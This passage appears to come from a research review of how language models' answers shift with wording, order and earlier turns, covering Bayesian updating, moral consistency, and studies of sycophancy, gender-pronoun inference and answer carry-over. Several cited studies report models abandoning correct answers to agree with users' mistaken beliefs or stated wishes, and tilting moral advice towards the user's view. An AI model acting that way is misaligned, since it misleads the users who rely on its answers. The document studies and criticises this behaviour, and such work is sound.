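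Random errors in the estimates of earlier belief can't explain this result, because they would push *M* below zero. If the judge rates an opening too high by chance, the next step will usually look like a fall. However, models may open cautiously and state their view more firmly later, in which case their wording changed more than their beliefs did. The study tested how models respond to their own reasoning, and He and colleagues leave how they respond to outside evidence for future work.

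### Irrelevant additions and the size of a shift

A remark that carries no information relevant to the question should not affect the answer. For example, a remark about a phone battery at 70% made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. Adding such a remark is an easy test to run, but the experimenter has to be right that it is irrelevant. People usually mention things for a reason, so a model might infer that the remark is relevant. Adding a remark also makes the prompt longer, so a careful experimenter would compare several remarks of the same length.

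When an addition is informative, the shift should grow with the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident that the hatchback is the safer car, and then a source says it is the wagon. The source is equally reliable whichever car is safer. Bayes' rule gives the following results:

| How often the source is right | Confidence in the hatchback afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 55% | 77% |
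| 70% | 63% |
| 95% | 17% |

A model that fell to 50% in every row would be responding to the presence of a contrary opinion rather than its value as evidence. This version of the test is harder to pass by luck than a check for any effect, and it can reveal both overreaction and underreaction. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) ran a related test and found that most models used labels about a source's reliability less than labels about how recent it was.

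Experimenters can judge the size of a shift by at least two standards. Igoe and colleagues checked shifts against which hypotheses were actually true. If a result doubles a model's odds on a hypothesis, hypotheses that receive such a boost should turn out true at about twice the odds of similar ones that don't. Every model they tested overreacted on average. The worst, a small Qwen model answering without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale.

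Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested each model's belief updates against its own probabilities. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a fan of Jane Austen and a fan of Shakespeare saying "I prefer reading social observers". Then they measured how much that remark changed the model's guess about someone's favourite author. For the models whose figures they list, the shifts were only about 30% to 48% as large as the models' own probabilities implied.

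These findings are compatible. A model can update less than its own probabilities imply and still more than the facts justify, if those probabilities greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. The studies also tested different models. Imran and colleagues used only models without chat training, with up to about 14 billion parameters. Comparing a model's updates with the truth is the better way to decide whether to rely on it, but incoherence is better judged against the model's own probabilities.

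Igoe and colleagues also tested coherence by combining evidence. They showed a model a result that supported a hypothesis, an invented opposite result, and then both together. They expected the two results together to shift the model's log odds for the hypothesis by the sum of their separate shifts. That is right only if the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Someone who saw the same experiment produce opposite results might reasonably suspect a laboratory mistake and discount both.

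A model may be more likely to give one answer for reasons unrelated to its source's label, so swapping two documents doesn't isolate the label's effect. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's small Gemma 4-e4b model two documents that recommended rival answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". One was labeled as the official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Fitch used four versions of each pair, so that each word appeared with each label in each position. Averaging over these versions in different ways separates the effects of the word, the label and the position. Minor changes of wording altered the effect of position about fivefold, so a single template is not enough to measure a model's position effect.

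### Telling the model that the order was random

A model that draws conclusions from a speaker's choice of order should stop doing so when told that the order was random. The same applies to the doctor's patient, who was 64% confident in the treatment after one wording and 33% after the other. If the patient learns that a coin toss decided the wording, their confidence should return to 50% in both cases.

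The patient may not fully believe this. If they are 90% sure about the coin toss and otherwise trust the doctor's usual habits, their estimate should be 51.5% after one wording and 48.5% after the other. So the wording can still reasonably shift their estimate, but by 3 points instead of 30.

If an order effect stays nearly as large after the model is told that the order is arbitrary, it doesn't rest on a sound inference about the speaker. It might still have begun as one, because training may have given the model a habit of reading meaning into order, which would be useful in most conversations. The model may be unable to switch off this habit even when the order means nothing, much as a visual illusion can persist after someone has measured the lines.

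If the effect disappears, the model may have inferred that the order is uninformative, or it may have taken "the order is random" as a polite instruction to ignore order and complied without making any inference. To check this, an experimenter could tell the model in other conversations that the user always puts the weaker option first. A model that reasons about the speaker should then lean towards the second option, while one that only obeys hints to ignore order has no reason to.

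*Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) reports something close to a disclosure test. The researchers gave models an image and a conflicting description, and swapped their order. In one condition, they told the models to go by the image if the two disagreed, which should have made the order irrelevant. The order effect was still 89% to 145% of its original size. However, the instruction was about which source to trust, not how the order came about, so the models may have failed to follow it for reasons unrelated to inference.

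### Showing the model both versions

Another approach is to show people both versions of a question and let them decide whether the difference matters. Daniel Kahneman wrote that he and Tversky eventually adopted this standard, that "it is the decision maker who should determine" whether two problems are the same. If someone answers the two versions differently and then decides that the difference between them shouldn't matter, their answers were incoherent by their own standard, and nobody else has to judge which descriptions are equivalent.

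Kahneman and Tversky reported that people wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which Deborah Frisch questioned people whose answers to the disease problem had changed with the wording. In one experiment 69% of them said the two versions should be treated the same, and in another only 47% did. In McKenzie and colleagues' own ground beef experiment, only 2% of participants changed their ratings after reading the arguments on both sides. Participants who had rated the two descriptions differently also found this more reasonable than the other participants did. They may have understood something the others missed, or they may have been justifying their own answers.

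An experimenter can do the same with a model by showing it two conversations in which it gave different answers. The model may answer that one was wrong, that both were right for different reasons, or that it has no preference and either was acceptable. But this verdict also depends on context, and may change with the order of the conversations or with how critical the question sounds. The experimenter would therefore have to counterbalance the order of the conversations and repeat the question in neutral words.

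Reflection also has less effect on a model than on a person. Someone who decides they were inconsistent can remember to do better, but a model may admit the mistake and then repeat it in the next conversation because its weights haven't changed. The admission would show that the model can recognise the standard, but not that it follows the standard when it answers.

Experimenters can learn more by asking the model for its reason and then testing that reason. If the stated reason for trusting the first item is that people tend to begin with what matters most, the effect should shrink when the order is random. If the stated reason is that the second conversation was about a different situation, experimenters can remove that difference and see whether the answers converge.

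### When context makes an option a different one

Economists usually assume that adding an option to a menu shouldn't reverse a choice between the options already on it. Amartya Sen gave counterexamples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In one, a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing when only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude. In another, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea instead of going home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

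Sen's cocaine example involves information leakage, since the menu reveals something about the host. In his apple example, the guest learns nothing new about apples or hosts, but taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. Sen concluded that we can't tell from a set of choices alone whether they are consistent, because we also need to know the person's aims and values.

Earlier turns in a conversation can change an act in the same way. If a model has promised a user that it will point out every mistake in a report, staying silent about a small one breaks that promise. In a new conversation, the same silence might be tact. A researcher who recorded both acts only as "stays silent about a small mistake" would wrongly conclude that a model was inconsistent if it treated them differently.

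But this defence is always available. We could describe a model as choosing "the wagon after a question about crash tests" in one conversation and "the hatchback after a question about fuel" in another. Described this way, the options differ, so the model never reversed a preference. The professor who paid $60 to end up with the same contract could likewise say that contract A is a different thing when B is on offer. If every difference in context creates a new option, then every pattern of choice is consistent and requiring consistency rules nothing out.

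The philosopher John Broome addressed this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Maurice can deny that his preferences are intransitive by counting staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering as different options.

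On Broome's account, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence works if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to care which trip he turned down. The professor's defence fails, because having another contract in the dean's drawer doesn't make the first one any better or worse.

This rule gives a plausible result for the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected. A physical harm is no less bad when it is listed second, so a reversal can't be justified on the grounds that reordering the list changes the options. The order might still be evidence of the writer's opinion, but that justification depends on what information the order carries, so researchers can test it by telling the model how the order was chosen.

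To apply Broome's account, we must already have a view about which preferences are rational, so we can't detect irrationality from the pattern of answers alone. Broome accepts this and concludes that rationality requires more than consistency. Someone who thinks rationality never determines what we should want will find this hard to accept, but they then need another way to stop the redescriptions. In experiments on models, researchers can partly address this problem by writing down which differences count before collecting answers.

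### Whether a model should be morally consistent

Disagreement about which differences count is greatest in ethics. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, treat moral inconsistency as a defect. They had three small open models answer three versions of a dilemma from a single ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism. They used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into formal logic, then checked each pair for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the standpoint and the scenario. Nokhiz and colleagues argue that developers can't align a model with human values if it doesn't keep to any values of its own.

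Their design controls for changes in moral framework, since a model that switched from utilitarianism to virtue ethics would naturally give a different answer. But they describe the versions as reflecting slightly different moral tensions. By Broome's standard, some of those differences could justify different answers, in which case part of the 78% would not be an error.

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that consistency is always good. They distinguish six meanings of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency in each sense is sometimes justified and even desirable. They would keep consistency as a defeasible norm, which a model may depart from when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify doing so and the model makes those reasons transparent. They therefore think that benchmarks that penalise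 every moral inconsistency are misguided, and they sketch one that would allow justified exceptions.

There is some support for treating ethics differently from matters of fact. If a model's factual answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, because true statements can't contradict one another. But values can conflict, as they did for Sartre's student. Queloz (2025) argues that moral and practical questions are less systematic than factual ones, and concludes that people should therefore rely less on models to deliberate for them. On that view, a model's moral advice isn't more trustworthy just because its inconsistency might be reasonable.

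The main objection to the proposal by Stenseke and colleagues is that a model can make up reasons after it has answered. If transparency requires only a persuasive explanation, a fluent model could justify almost any inconsistency, and the most fluent models would look the most reasonable.

Requiring a model to give a reason for answering differently is a stronger test if the reason also has to predict other answers. Suppose a model advises one user to report a colleague's mistake and another to keep quiet, and cites the risk to patients as the difference. If that reason holds, the model should change its advice when the experimenter removes the risk, keep the same advice when only the names and the order of the facts change, and apply the same distinction to a similar case it hasn't seen. A reason that passes these checks isn't just an after-the-fact excuse, though it may still be a poor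 moral reason.

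## Whether models respond to information or to its arrangement

The previous section suggested checking whether a model's answers shift more when the evidence is stronger. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, and kept the ones that a model answered correctly. They then asked those questions again, adding a sentence in favour of the wrong answer that another model picked as most plausible.

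In some versions the user said "I believe the answer is C". In others the user attributed the same answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several sources that agreed. The model could also call a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer.

Every kind of source changed some answers. Experts and textbooks changed them far more often than the user's own belief did, and the user's belief changed them more often than a friend's. The lookup tool changed answers especially often, and most models followed its result nearly as often when the user merely reported it. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually gave the source's, whereas deference to the user alone would have produced the user's answer.

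Shapira and colleagues also gave a source a track record. Models adopted its answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, which is what Bayes' rule recommends. Suppose a question has ten options. A model gives 90% to the right one, 5% to the wrong one that the source picks, and 5% to the other eight together. If the source's mistakes fall evenly across the wrong options, the model should update as follows:

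| Source's accuracy | Probability of the source's answer | Probability of the model's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 85% |
| 50% | 32% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% |

Even a source that is usually wrong provides some evidence here, because guessing would be right only 10% of the time. But a model this confident should switch only for the most accurate source. The experiment recorded each model's choice but not its confidence, so it shows that models respond to reliability but not that they give it the right weight.

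Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is a kind of excessive updating. They judge how much weight an assertion deserves by the support available when the model answers, because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular assertion is true.

### When the user can't see the answer

A model could also agree with users because its training rewarded pleasing replies. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some conversations that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both cases.

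In a separate check, the models also had to choose between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply. They used the information about the audience when it mattered to the choice, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

This is good evidence that the models weren't tailoring each answer to whoever would read it, but it doesn't rule out that approval played a part in training. A model that learned to agree with users might still do so when no user is present. The instructions in both cases also specified that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any tendency to please.

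Another result from the same paper is harder to explain as a response to evidence. Users told two small open models that they wanted a particular answer, for example by saying "I'd be pleased if you said C". A user's preference is no evidence that an answer is correct, yet Llama 3.1 8B gave up a correct answer 58% of the time, about as often as when users expressed a belief or a doubt (57%). Qwen 2.5 7B did so 74% of the time, compared with 51% for beliefs and doubts.

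A system prompt (instructions a developer places before the conversation) warning against sycophancy reduced how often Llama gave in to wishes from 58% to 4%, but its rate for beliefs and doubts fell only from 57% to 22%. So Llama could treat a wish differently from a belief, but it didn't by default. The same prompt had less effect on Qwen, which still gave in to wishes 42% of the time.

### Less deference, less learning

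A model can avoid sycophancy by ignoring every suggestion, so Shapira and colleagues tested whether less sycophantic models were also more stubborn. They added questions that a model had got wrong, each with a suggestion of the right answer, which made half of the suggestions in the test correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
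| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

An ordinary sycophancy test would favour Opus 5, but even if Opus 5 rejected every false suggestion from credible sources, it accepted at most about 54% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions from credible sources. This is partly excusable, since a textbook deserves some trust even when it is wrong, but Sonnet 5 also accepted 78% of users' suggestions, which is much harder to defend.

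Sonnet 5 responded more than Opus 5 to the source of an answer. Its odds of adopting an answer were about 14 times higher when the answer came from a credible source than when it came from the user, compared with only 1.4 times higher for Opus 5. A model can therefore defer less to users without being better at judging whom to believe.

Opus 5 may just be less likely to change its first answers. To rule out such differences between models, the researchers also compared each model with itself, before and after they tried to reduce its sycophancy with system prompts that warned only about deferring to the user and, in the small models, by adjusting their internal activity. When the user's influence fell, the influence of credible sources fell too. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the four large models and 0.90 in the small ones.

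Shapira and colleagues then looked for a common cause inside the small models. For each weight, they estimated how much setting it to zero would discourage sycophantic answers. Out of several billion weights, they protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the others to zero. They chose these 1,000 without using any examples of credible sources.

On new questions, this reduced Llama's rate of giving in to users from 57% to 38%, while zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. But it also made Llama worse at accepting corrections. When Llama's first answer was wrong, a correction from a credible source raised the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of the right answer by an average of 2.9, down from 6.1. Llama's scores on general tests hardly changed, and it could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples, so the loss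 was fairly specific.

When the researchers repeated the selection of 1,000 weights using only claims from credible sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating it with new examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70–85%. Deferring to users and learning from credible sources therefore seem to be different processes that share some mechanisms. Developers who measure only sycophancy may reward a model for ignoring corrections.

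### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Shapira and colleagues used questions with known answers, but many questions about morals and the future have no known answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) instead judged a model by its own probabilities. They asked models how a conversation such as a negotiation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a particular country would find an action acceptable.

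A model first estimates the probability of an outcome X, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if X were true and if X were false. The researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate from these estimates the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence. They compare this with the probability the model actually gives under three prompts. The neutral prompt includes nobody's opinion, the third-party prompt attributes a belief in X to someone with a common first name, and the user prompt includes "I believe" X. The difference between the model's answers to the last two prompts shows how much more an opinion influences the model when it is the user's.

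Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a negotiation ending in a deal. It also assigns a 60% probability to the buyer raising their offer if a deal is coming, and 30% if not. If the buyer then raises their offer, the model's estimates imply that it should now give a deal a probability of (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 57%.

Now suppose the user says they expect a deal, and this multiplies the model's odds by 1.5. The effect on its error depends on how it had responded to the evidence:

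- A model that had updated too much, to 65%, goes up to 74%. Its error grows from 8 points to 16.
- A model that had updated too little, to 45%, goes up to 55%. Its error shrinks from 12 points to 2.

The second model ends up closer to the right figure, but it did not reason better about the offer. If the user had expected the talks to fail, an equally strong influence would have lowered the model's estimate to 35%, 22 points too low. Atwell and colleagues therefore treat such improvements as two errors that happen to cancel out.

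They report average shifts in log odds. The table converts these to show where a neutral estimate of 50% would end up:

| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini responded to a stranger's opinion almost as much as to the user's, as it might if it treated opinions as evidence. The two small Llama models responded only to the user's opinion. The prompts gave no reason to think the user was better informed than the stranger, as a user might be about their own affairs, so the Llama models' result looks much more like sycophancy than inference.

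The benchmark for measuring error accounts for the evidence but gives the user's stated opinion no weight, so it can penalize a model for treating a sensible person's opinion as weak evidence. A fairer benchmark would also use the model's estimates of how likely the user would be to expect a deal if one were coming and if one weren't, and apply Bayes' rule again.

The other weakness concerns the finding that sycophancy increases error in models that update too much. This is partly true by definition, because an estimate that is already too high must become less accurate when it rises. The experiment does show the size of the changes. A user's opinion raised Claude Haiku 4.5's error by about 3 percentage points where its neutral estimate was too high, and reduced it by about 9 where the estimate was too low. Its overall error barely changed, so neither effect is visible in the average.

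Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on the estimates that had best fitted its own probabilities. Before training, the user's opinion would have moved an estimate of 50% to 76%, and a stranger's opinion would have had almost no effect. After training, the user's opinion would have moved it to 68% and a stranger's to 66%. The training nearly removed the extra influence of the user's opinion, but it also made the model much more responsive to opinions in general.

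### Moral advice and the order of reasons

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) studied moral advice, where the role of evidence is less obvious, in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. In one dilemma, a user buying supplies for a charity event on a small budget notices that the cheap goods in a dollar store come from sweatshops, and asks whether to buy them.

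Each dilemma had one reason for acting and one against. The researchers varied the order of the reasons and whether the user gave them in one message or two. In some conversations the user also stated a view, added a relevant fact, or remarked on something like the weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated each final recommendation from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample of these ratings, it agreed exactly with human raters 86% of the time.

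The models were good at ignoring small talk. Irrelevant remarks moved the average recommendation by less than 0.03 points, while relevant facts moved it by as much as 0.66. Other changes that Tennant and colleagues considered morally irrelevant had larger effects:

- Swapping the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model.
- Splitting the reasons over two messages reversed it in 10–24%.
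- A user's stated view moved the recommendations of the Gemini and GPT models towards it by 0.04–0.13 points on average, or 2–6.5% of the scale. It had no significant effect on Claude.

The order of the reasons doesn't affect whether buying sweatshop goods is wrong, but Tennant and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it may show what the user wants to hear. Suppose the user first mentions the sweatshops, the model advises against buying, and the user replies that the cheap goods would provide everything the event needs. In an ordinary conversation, that reply would be an objection to the advice. If the reasons came in the opposite order, the user would seem to be objecting to buying.

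On average, models leaned towards the reason that came second, but the lean was statistically significant only when the user gave the reasons in separate messages and the model replied in between. When both reasons came in one message, their order had no significant average effect on any of the four models. This is evidence against a simple preference for whatever the model read last. The models may have treated the second message as pushback, or their own first reply may have affected what followed (see the next section). Telling a model that the user had drawn the two reasons at random would help separate these explanations.

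One of Claude's conversations may be an example of a model using the conversation history well. A user asked whether to expose a resort that exploited local people and damaged the environment. The user then said that armed guards were searching departing guests' devices, and asked whether to drop the idea. Claude advised the user to stay safe and report the resort after getting home. It also pointed out that each message had added a new reason to do nothing. Claude seems to have inferred something about the user's motives from the sequence of messages, although Tennant and colleagues suggest that it may have suspected a test.

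Even if order reveals what a user wants, that is a weak reason to reverse moral advice. Wanting to buy the goods doesn't improve conditions in the sweatshop. The user's wish may show how much the event matters to them, which could reasonably change the advice, but only in a close case.

Some of the reversals may also have been random. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, with the temperature set to 0, which makes a model pick its most probable token each time. They note that commercial models can still vary at this setting, and that cost prevented more runs. They therefore couldn't tell how often a recommendation would have changed if they had repeated the same conversation.

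That comparison matters because even a fairly consistent model can produce many reversals. If a model recommends buying the goods in 90% of identical conversations, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, which is within the 13–22% range reported for order. Variation at temperature 0 is probably smaller. Random variation also wouldn't make models consistently favour the second reason, so at least part of the order effect is real. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the reported reversals are due to order.

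The effect of users' views is easier to interpret, because the two versions of the conversation differed only in which side the user took. Tennant and colleagues call it moral deliberative sycophancy, because models seemed to adjust their arguments as well as their verdicts. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to look for language that rationalised the user's choice, it found more after users had stated a view. But it also found some when they hadn't, so the language wasn't always a response to the user's opinion.

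A shift of 0.13 points is about half a step on the nine-point rating scale. A thoughtful friend might lean that far towards someone's own view of a close dilemma. Some individual shifts were as large as 1.5 points, enough to turn clear advice against an action into clear advice for it. A shift that large would be much harder to justify, but each conversation was run only once, which is too little to show that the user's view caused it.

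### A pronoun that should make no difference

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, tried to find context that carried no relevant information. Five open models had to fill a blank with "she" or "he" in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some prompts, an earlier sentence about the same two people said that the customer's car would be ready in the morning and called it either "her car" or "his car", which indicates the customer's gender but not the mechanic's.

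All five models nevertheless tended to repeat the gender of the first pronoun. Unrelated openings such as "The sky is blue" usually had a smaller effect. Without an opening sentence, four models' choices correlated with stereotypes about who does which job. Most of these correlations disappeared when the opening contained a pronoun. A researcher who tested for gender bias with isolated sentences could therefore find a pattern that disappears when an opening sentence with a pronoun is added.

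A tendency to repeat the last pronoun would explain much of this. To test for a further effect, Kumar and colleagues used Contextuality-by-Default, a mathematical method that tests whether two answers depend on each other in a way that changes in their separate averages can't explain. Their version builds on the QQ equality from the Clinton and Gore poll, which holds when the share of differing answers is the same whichever question comes first.

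The method compares two orders of a pair of sentences. In one, the customer's pronoun comes first and the model chooses the mechanic's. In the other, the mechanic's comes first and the model chooses the customer's. If "she" counts as 1 and "he" as −1, the test is:

ΔC = |change in agreement| − (|change in mechanic's average| + |change in customer's average|)

Agreement here means the share of cases in which the two pronouns match minus the share in which they differ. The terms in brackets remove the effect of a pronoun becoming more or less common when the order changes. If ΔC is above zero, the pair counts as contextual.

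For example, the first pronoun might be "she" half the time, and the model might repeat it 90% of the time when the customer's pronoun comes first but only 60% of the time when the mechanic's does. Agreement is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the customer-first order and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in the mechanic-first order. If "she" and "he" stay equally common overall, both averages remain at zero and ΔC is 0.6. A model that repeated the pronoun 90% of the time in both orders would get a ΔC of zero.

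The share of the 180 sentence pairs that were contextual ranged from 19% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4. In those pairs, the link between the two pronouns differed with the order by more than the changes in their averages could explain. These percentages are not the share of answers that changed or were wrong.

Kumar and colleagues take this to show that the models did more than repeat pronouns. But the result only rules out repeating them at the same rate in both sentences. The imaginary model above only repeats pronouns, and it still counts as contextual because it does so more often in one sentence than in the other. The share of contextual pairs also depended on the order of the options in the prompt. For GPT-OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter when the masculine pronoun came first and 3% when the feminine pronoun did.

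The paper's formula for agreement also has a problem, because it multiplies the two pronouns' separate averages and so assumes they are independent. The product of two numbers between −1 and 1 can't change by more than the two numbers' changes added together, so ΔC could never be above zero with this formula. The reported percentages presumably come from how often the pronouns actually matched, but the method needs clarifying before anyone relies on them.

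The models may also have linked the blank to the wrong person. When Kumar and colleagues asked which of the two people the blank referred to, the models answered correctly only 45–74% of the time. If a model wrongly links the blank to the customer, and an earlier sentence mentioned "her car", then "she" is a sensible answer based on relevant information about the wrong person. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know whether people would make the same mistake.

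Of the four experiments, this one gives the clearest example of models responding to something a careful reader would ignore. But it gives little evidence about whether they have stable preferences. Nothing in the sentence settled the mechanic's gender, and the models had to choose, so either pronoun was acceptable. Their choices are more like non-attitudes than preferences.

### From beliefs to preferences

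Evidence has a clear role in answering a question of fact. The large models that Shapira and colleagues tested behaved roughly as we would expect if models respond to information rather than its arrangement, although they trusted users too much.

The role of context is less clear for preferences. A model can infer from a remark such as "I love station wagons" which car would suit the user, but the remark doesn't seem to bear on which of two outcomes the model itself would rather bring about, unless the model prefers that users get what they want. Moral advice falls somewhere in between. A user's opinion shows what they could accept, and it may be some evidence of what is right if they have thought about it carefully.

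We also can't assume that the same process causes all these shifts. When Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of Llama's weights to zero, it became less likely to accept users' factual mistakes, but the change had no consistent effect on how much it praised users' work or endorsed their personal views. In one test of subjective questions, Llama adopted the user's framing in 91% of cases both before and after the change.

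A better test for preferences would use one remark with several questions. After the user says they love station wagons, a researcher could ask in separate conversations whether a station wagon or a hatchback is safer, which one the user should buy, and whether the model would rather support a charity that restores old station wagons or one that restores old hatchbacks. The remark should clearly affect the buying advice but not the safety judgment. If it changed the model's choice of charity as much as it changed the buying advice, learning what car the user wants would be a poor explanation for the change in that choice.

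## What earlier answers and long conversations do to later answers

Tennant and colleagues studied moral advice from models and found that the models leaned towards the second of two reasons only when they had replied to the first before getting the second, so their own replies may have caused the lean. An earlier answer can give a model a good reason to answer the next question differently, but the model may also just continue in the direction it started.

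A model's one-word answer usually gives it no new information about the world, because the answer came from weights and text the model already had. If a model is 70% confident that chess is a sport and says so, it should still be 70% confident afterwards. If it treated its own "Yes" as testimony from an independent witness who is right 70% of the time, it would count the same evidence twice and its confidence would rise to 84%. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a bias of roughly this kind, in which models stick with their first choice when they get contrary advice. The models also give opposing advice far more weight than an ideal observer would, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

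An earlier answer can also be relevant because it sets a definition, creates a precedent, or shows which role the model is playing. For example, a model that has called esports a sport has adopted a loose definition of the word and should use the same definition in its next answer. The effect of an earlier answer should depend on how the two questions are related. Calling a tomato a fruit is a reason not to call it a vegetable, but calling politicians honest is a reason to call them trustworthy too. If a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" more likely in both cases, the model is merely carrying over its earlier answer.

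### How one word changes the next answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how an earlier answer changes a later one in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. He wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 things, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. He paired each question with every other question about the same thing, in both orders, which gave 3,600 ordered pairs. For each pair, he inserted "Yes" as the model's answer to the first question in one conversation and "No" in another, then read the probabilities of its answer to the second question. The two conversations differed in a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the second answer.

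He measured the difference in log odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%, and negative below 50%. The coupling of a pair is:

coupling = log odds of a second Yes after a first Yes − log odds of a second Yes after a first No

If a model says Yes to the second question 80% of the time after a Yes and 60% of the time after a No, the coupling is the difference in log odds, 1.39 − 0.41, or about 1. A positive coupling means that a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second more likely. A large coupling need not change the answer, since going from 99% to 99.9% is a shift of 2.3 in log odds. This matters because, when Armstrong asked the second question alone, chat-trained models gave one answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of the pairs.

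Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it moved by an average of 71 points, and a first Yes made a second Yes more likely for every pair, which looks like plain repetition. But in 15 of the 19 chat-trained models, a first Yes made a second Yes less likely for more than half of the pairs. In the three models without chat training, a first Yes usually made a second Yes more likely.

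Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the list after "No" from the list after "Yes" and called the result the question's commitment direction. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.85. He also averaged the directions across topics to get a shared direction for each model. Removing this direction from a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, whereas removing a random direction left most or all of it.

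If one direction works for both chess and politicians, the model probably carries forward largely the fact that it said Yes, and little about what it said Yes to. An earlier Yes made another Yes more likely for some questions and less likely for others, depending mainly on the second question. Inference from one answer to another should depend on both questions, so this looks more like carry-over, though more complicated than repetition.

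Removing the shared direction affects more than consistency. It changed 34% and 40% of two Qwen3 models' answers to questions asked in isolation, even when Armstrong left the first token of the conversation unchanged to limit the damage. The direction therefore seems to be partly a general tendency to answer Yes or No.

### An imaginary survey respondent

In Armstrong's main experiment, the system prompt described the model as "a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey." The prompt didn't specify which adult, so the first answer was evidence about who the model was supposed to be.

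Suppose half of adults are trusting and say Yes 80% of the time to each of two questions, whether most politicians are honest and whether they are trustworthy. The other half are suspicious and say Yes 20% of the time. A respondent chosen at random has a 50% chance of saying Yes to the second question. If they said Yes to the first, there is an 80% chance that they are trusting, so the chance of a second Yes rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. After a No, it falls to 32%. A perfect simulation of this survey would therefore have a coupling of about 1.5, not zero.

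So the size of a coupling in the main experiment can't tell us how irrational a model is. For that, we would need to know how closely real adults' answers to the same questions go together. But the survey role doesn't explain the whole pattern either, as Armstrong's comparison with a prompt for "a helpful assistant" suggests:

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling, as a survey respondent | Pairs with positive coupling, as an assistant |
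|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 46% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 changed the most. When it played a survey respondent, ten of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, produced the whole effect. When it played an assistant, the same heads pushed its answers the opposite way. The meaning of the questions can't explain the reversal, because the questions were identical. A good simulation of a survey would also be unlikely to have negative couplings for 88% of pairs, because many of the questions, such as those about honesty and trustworthiness, call for similar judgments. The model may have been contrasting similar questions, as the students in Strack and colleagues' study seem to have done, but Armstrong's experiment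 doesn't test this.

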